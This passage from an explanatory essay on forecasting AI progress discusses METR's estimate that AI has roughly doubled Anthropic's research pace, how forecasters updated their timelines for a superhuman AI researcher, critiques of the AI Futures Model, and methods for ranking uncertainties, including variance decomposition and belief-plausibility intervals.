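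The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the public benchmark scores show less acceleration than METR found. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to a factor of about 1.4. If AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. That is the top of the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, so Ord's reading would give little reason for a large update.

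Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the benchmark scores. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but readers have to trust METR on the point they most need to check.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. Tadepalli, whose takeoff model ranked efficiency first, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced of it.

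Other problems could bias the estimate either way. It could be too high because it covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Infobae notes that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

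Staff reports of their own productivity add little evidence. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace of progress.

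Nobody knows how to convert labour uplift into a speedup in overall progress. Redwood Research quotes an earlier estimate from Anthropic that doubling the pace of progress through labour uplift would require roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic was then seeing. Redwood disagreed and guessed that speeding up labour 40-fold would much more than double the pace. Self-reported uplift has since tripled, from 4x to 12x, and METR thinks the pace of progress has roughly doubled. If these numbers are approximately right, Anthropic overestimated the uplift needed.

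Some acceleration therefore seems well supported, though its size is less certain. Estimates of how much of it is due to AI depend heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How far the forecasts moved

In August, the probability that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, and even lower in the other forecasters' versions. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

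Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
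| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's figures exaggerate the role of AI, several forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

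The last method also relies on unusual runs of the model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, more than 96% of the probability was on slower progress, and the remaining runs may match the observation for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the earlier figure implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly. They called their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

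Others updated by different amounts. Greenblatt admitted to having been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. thezvi thought SAR in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely and worried that some people were overreacting. thezvi also thought much of the update was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up.

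A measurement of the overall pace of progress changed these forecasts more than any other result. In the AI Futures Model, that pace is an output that depends on many inputs, so a ranking of inputs would not have included it. Measuring it can rule out many combinations of input values, even if it does not determine any single value.

A calculation in August would probably also have undervalued METR's study, because the forecasters thought a result like this was so unlikely. Someone choosing research should therefore estimate a study's value both if the experts' ranges are right and if they are too narrow.

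### Whether forecasts have changed decisions or funding

METR's estimate bears directly on whether Anthropic should strengthen its security and monitoring, which it had promised to do once AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

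Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold of 2 and is evaluating the implications. A small error matters a great deal this close to the threshold. The benchmark evidence alone could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides.

It is harder to show that forecasting research in general has changed what people do. Critics of grants for this research argue that anyone who says a forecast informed a policy or a career choice must also show that the effect was good. They add that work justified mainly by its relevance to AI should compete for money with other work on AI.

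The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) broadly accepts both points. FRI replies that its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, as well as US national security officials and government agencies in the US and Britain, but that most of the details are confidential. FRI shows them to its funders, who judge the work's value. Outsiders cannot check those judgements, and the funders have an interest in believing their money was well spent.

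In one public example, FRI says findings from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helped prompt the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to request proposals for better AI benchmarks. The foundation's announcement cites the tournament. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the results indicated that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact.

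This is close to the ideal use of a ranking, since a low score for existing measurements led a funder to pay for new ones. However, the same foundation paid for FRI's adversarial collaboration, so it was already unusually interested in forecasting and might have asked for better benchmarks anyway.

Funders are also paying for direct measurement. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, partly to track recursive self-improvement. METR does not say whether any ranking of uncertainties influenced the donors.

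FRI compares itself with research organisations that produce public information, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are real but spread out. It argues that governments and foundations spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a small fraction of that on better forecasts is reasonable. This argument depends on the forecasts being good. FRI's chief executive has been disappointed by how often typical experts and superforecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, and FRI is using the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to find people who do better.

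FRI also expects AI to make forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would make it practical to collect the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find cruxes. Ranking possible studies would then cost less, but someone would still have to carry out the studies.

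## Uncertainty that the rankings leave out

A variance decomposition divides a forecast's spread among the inputs that vary in a model or the answers that a survey collected. If modellers fix a quantity at one value, its share is zero, however little anyone knows about it.

This happened in the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC. It allowed for uncertainty about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets quicker, but not about how much quicker. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, whenever doublings got quicker, each took exactly 10% less time than the last. A ranking of the model's inputs would therefore have attributed none of the forecast's uncertainty to that 10%.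 In the December 2025 model, changing the same quantity can move the forecast arrival of AC by 21 years.

Structural uncertainty also includes wrong equations and missing factors, which no amount of varying the inputs will reveal.

### How changes to the model moved the forecast

With every input at its median, the April model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings get quicker and in September 2028 if they don't. The December model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger gap, of about five years:

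| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to software progress | About 1 year |

New data on time horizons account for only 0.6 of those years. Much of the rest came from correcting the equations. In the April model, steady percentage gains in software never got harder to achieve. Its builders had not realised they were assuming this, so they could not have given a range for it.

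### Adjustments by judgement

Forecasters often allow for structural uncertainty by changing the model's output. For example, Lifland moved the December model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile for AC from 2062 to 2085.

The main reason was unknown flaws in the model. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to a version of the April model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate. The other reason was that AI companies might run short of training data. The model does not account for this because it assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

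These adjustments can matter more than any input. Lifland's adjustment widened the gap between the median and the 90th percentile from about 31 years to 52.5, so the square of the gap nearly tripled. If the variance grew by the same factor, and the extra variance is unrelated to the inputs, an input that explained 60% of the model's variance would explain only about 21% of the variance in the adjusted forecast, while the adjustment would account for about 65%.

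Adjustments can also make a forecast earlier. Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland therefore raised the chance that superintelligence follows AC within three years from 43% to 60%. As a result, Lifland's median was about 1.5 years later than the model's for AC but 1.5 years earlier for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the forecast in both directions.

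### Model choice as an input

An analyst can include some of this doubt in the calculation by treating the choice of model as another input. The analyst gives each model a weight, and each run of the simulation first picks a model at random according to those weights. The analyst can then use the law of total variance to calculate the share of the forecast's variance that comes from the choice of model.

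An estimate of how much model choice adds to the uncertainty reflects only the disagreement between existing models. Suppose two equally weighted models have mean dates of 2030 and 2034, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. The variance is 16 within the models and 4 between them, so model choice accounts for 20% of the total. Suppose also that a third model, which nobody has built, would have a mean of 2060, the same standard deviation, and deserve a 10% weight. Including it would raise the share for model choice to 82% and more than quadruple the total variance.

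The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts combine three anchors for AC (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue), using weights that each forecaster chose. Because the three anchors gave similar dates, the choice between them would have accounted for little of the variance. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before working out the results, and he took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence.

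But the three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC requires. They share the rest of the model, including projections of computing power that the group had not updated since December, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Although the three methods agreed, METR's estimate three months later surprised Lifland and colleagues.

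### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the April model. One of its objections was to the accelerating trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever it is today, even if today's AI could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones.

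The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers today's time horizon should also lengthen today's doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Working backwards gives a first doubling that takes nearly 17 years and puts an infinite time horizon about 166 years away. This answers the objection, but it means an analyst can't sensibly vary either input while holding the other fixed.

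titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched past time horizons poorly. The group traced much of the mismatch to a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research on the way to the milestone. Fixing it delayed the forecast by nine months. The accelerating trend then fitted the past much better, though the builders admit this was luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

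Many other curves fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts. The group agreed with titotal about this, so it bases its case for acceleration on theory. It argues that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one task to another. Lifland checked the constant 10% against personal experience of coding, which suggested that each doubling gets about 7% easier as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. The group kept a constant rate because it had found no better formula as simple.

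titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model. The group replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better.

titotal was right that the model was unreliable. The group fixed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few smaller changes of its own. Together these moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. However, a better model does not always give a more accurate date. The group now expects AI to automate AI research fully in 2027, and if that is right, the faulty model will have come closer than the corrected one. Its errors would have partly cancelled out whatever else it got wrong.

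The group paid each critic $500. A $1,000 study of any single input seems unlikely to move the forecast by 27 months.

### Agreement and shared error

Experts who read the same sources can make the same mistake, and measures of their uncertainty may not show it. Suppose Ruth's forecast for a milestone centres on 2033 and Omar's on 2035, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. The pooled variance is 10, of which 9 is within-expert uncertainty and 1 is disagreement. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the average squared error of the pooled forecast is

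10 + (2034 − 2028)² = 46

The experts' shared error accounts for 36 of the 46, or 78%. Before 2028, an analyst would have seen only the remaining 10 and concluded that the experts largely agreed.

In July 2022, Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2060 to about 2050, partly because both Lifland and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two benchmarks.

### Forecasters' record on AI

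Different groups of forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better but still expected it to be too slow. The table includes FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's.

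| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Most forecasters: AI completes 3-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
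| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2054 | September 2026 |

AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Progress was also slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, so the underestimates mainly concern capabilities and revenue.

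These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's own forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so a single surprise affected many forecasts. Eighteen months of data can't show that experts will always underestimate the pace of progress.

They do suggest that many elicited ranges were too narrow on the fast side. Most of the errors went in one direction, so widening both sides equally would be a poor correction. Correcting only the fast side can change a ranking. In the G/r example, the rate of progress, r, explains 28% of the variance in log years. If its high value should have been 2 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1, r would explain 61% and rank above the gap, G.

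### Intervals instead of single probabilities

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that experts need more than a single probability to describe AI risk. There is little data on AI catastrophes, so most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance.

In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides don't. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the upper one Plausibility. Counting only the sides you have seen would give a probability of 1/3.

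Suppose the chance that an AI milestone arrives within five years has the same limits. For the government that can pay 3 units to prepare and gain 10 if the milestone arrives in time, preparing is worth between −1.3 and 3.7 units on average. Because this range includes both losses and gains, it does not settle whether to prepare. A government that guards against the worst average result would not prepare, while one that uses the probability of 1/3 would.

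Intervals can also show what people disagree about. The sceptics and concerned participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of about 250. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics think they have strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned participants think hardly anyone knows anything. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe.

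Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against it, so an analyst has to ask the experts which they mean.

| Meaning of the remainder | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
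| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from the same articles | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that experts have independent evidence. When experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling suits experts who have read the same articles. If an analyst treats such experts as independent, Dempster's rule counts the same evidence against a catastrophe twice, and the result falls from 17% to 4.2%.

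Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different results is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility may be no easier to estimate accurately than probabilities.

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty as probabilities, would say that ignorance does not need separate mathematics. If each unseen side of the die has a 50% chance of having a star, the overall chance of rolling one is 5/12, or 42%. At those odds, the government should prepare. The Bayesian can also calculate the value of looking at the unseen sides first, which cannot be calculated from the interval alone. There is a 1/8 chance that none has a star, in which case looking would let the government avoid an average loss of 1.33, so looking is worth about 0.17.

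Lifland argues similarly in the reply to titotal that people can't avoid acting on some estimate of when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school because they think AGI is too speculative to consider is acting as if it were far away, while someone who avoids any long commitment because the future is unclear is acting as if it might be near.

This is a good argument for using probabilities in decisions, but it does not show which probability to use. If each unseen side has a 10% chance of a star instead of 50%, the overall chance falls to 22% and the government should not prepare. Reporting the interval as well would show the government that its decision depends on a guess. Lohn also recommends using both, by still asking experts for a probability and then asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

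### Meta-uncertainties

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which tried pile sorting, planned to include some of these doubts in its model as "meta-uncertainties", factors that should affect a decision but do not correspond to any specific question about AI. Examples are the reliability of long-term forecasts and of the project's own elicitation, mistakes in the model's structure, and unknown unknowns. If long-term forecasting seemed unreliable, for instance, the model's conclusions would be less confident.

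One way to do this is to mix the model's forecast with a vaguer fallback forecast. Brendan Halstead's August adjustments can serve as an example. The AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the numbers to 60% and 80%. Two very different mixtures would give the same result:

| Weight on the model | Fallback chance by 2030 | Fallback chance by 2035 | Variance share of "is the model right?", 2030 question |
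|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 4.2% |

Halstead's forecast can't show which mixture is right, even though the share for doubt about the model is three times as large in the first mixture as in the second. An analyst can therefore make a forecast more honest by including meta-uncertainties without learning how much they matter.

More specific doubts are easier to rank. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, which could shorten a long takeoff. Halstead allowed for this by giving each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. An analyst could vary that limit like any other input and calculate its share of the variance, although the four options are Halstead's guesses.
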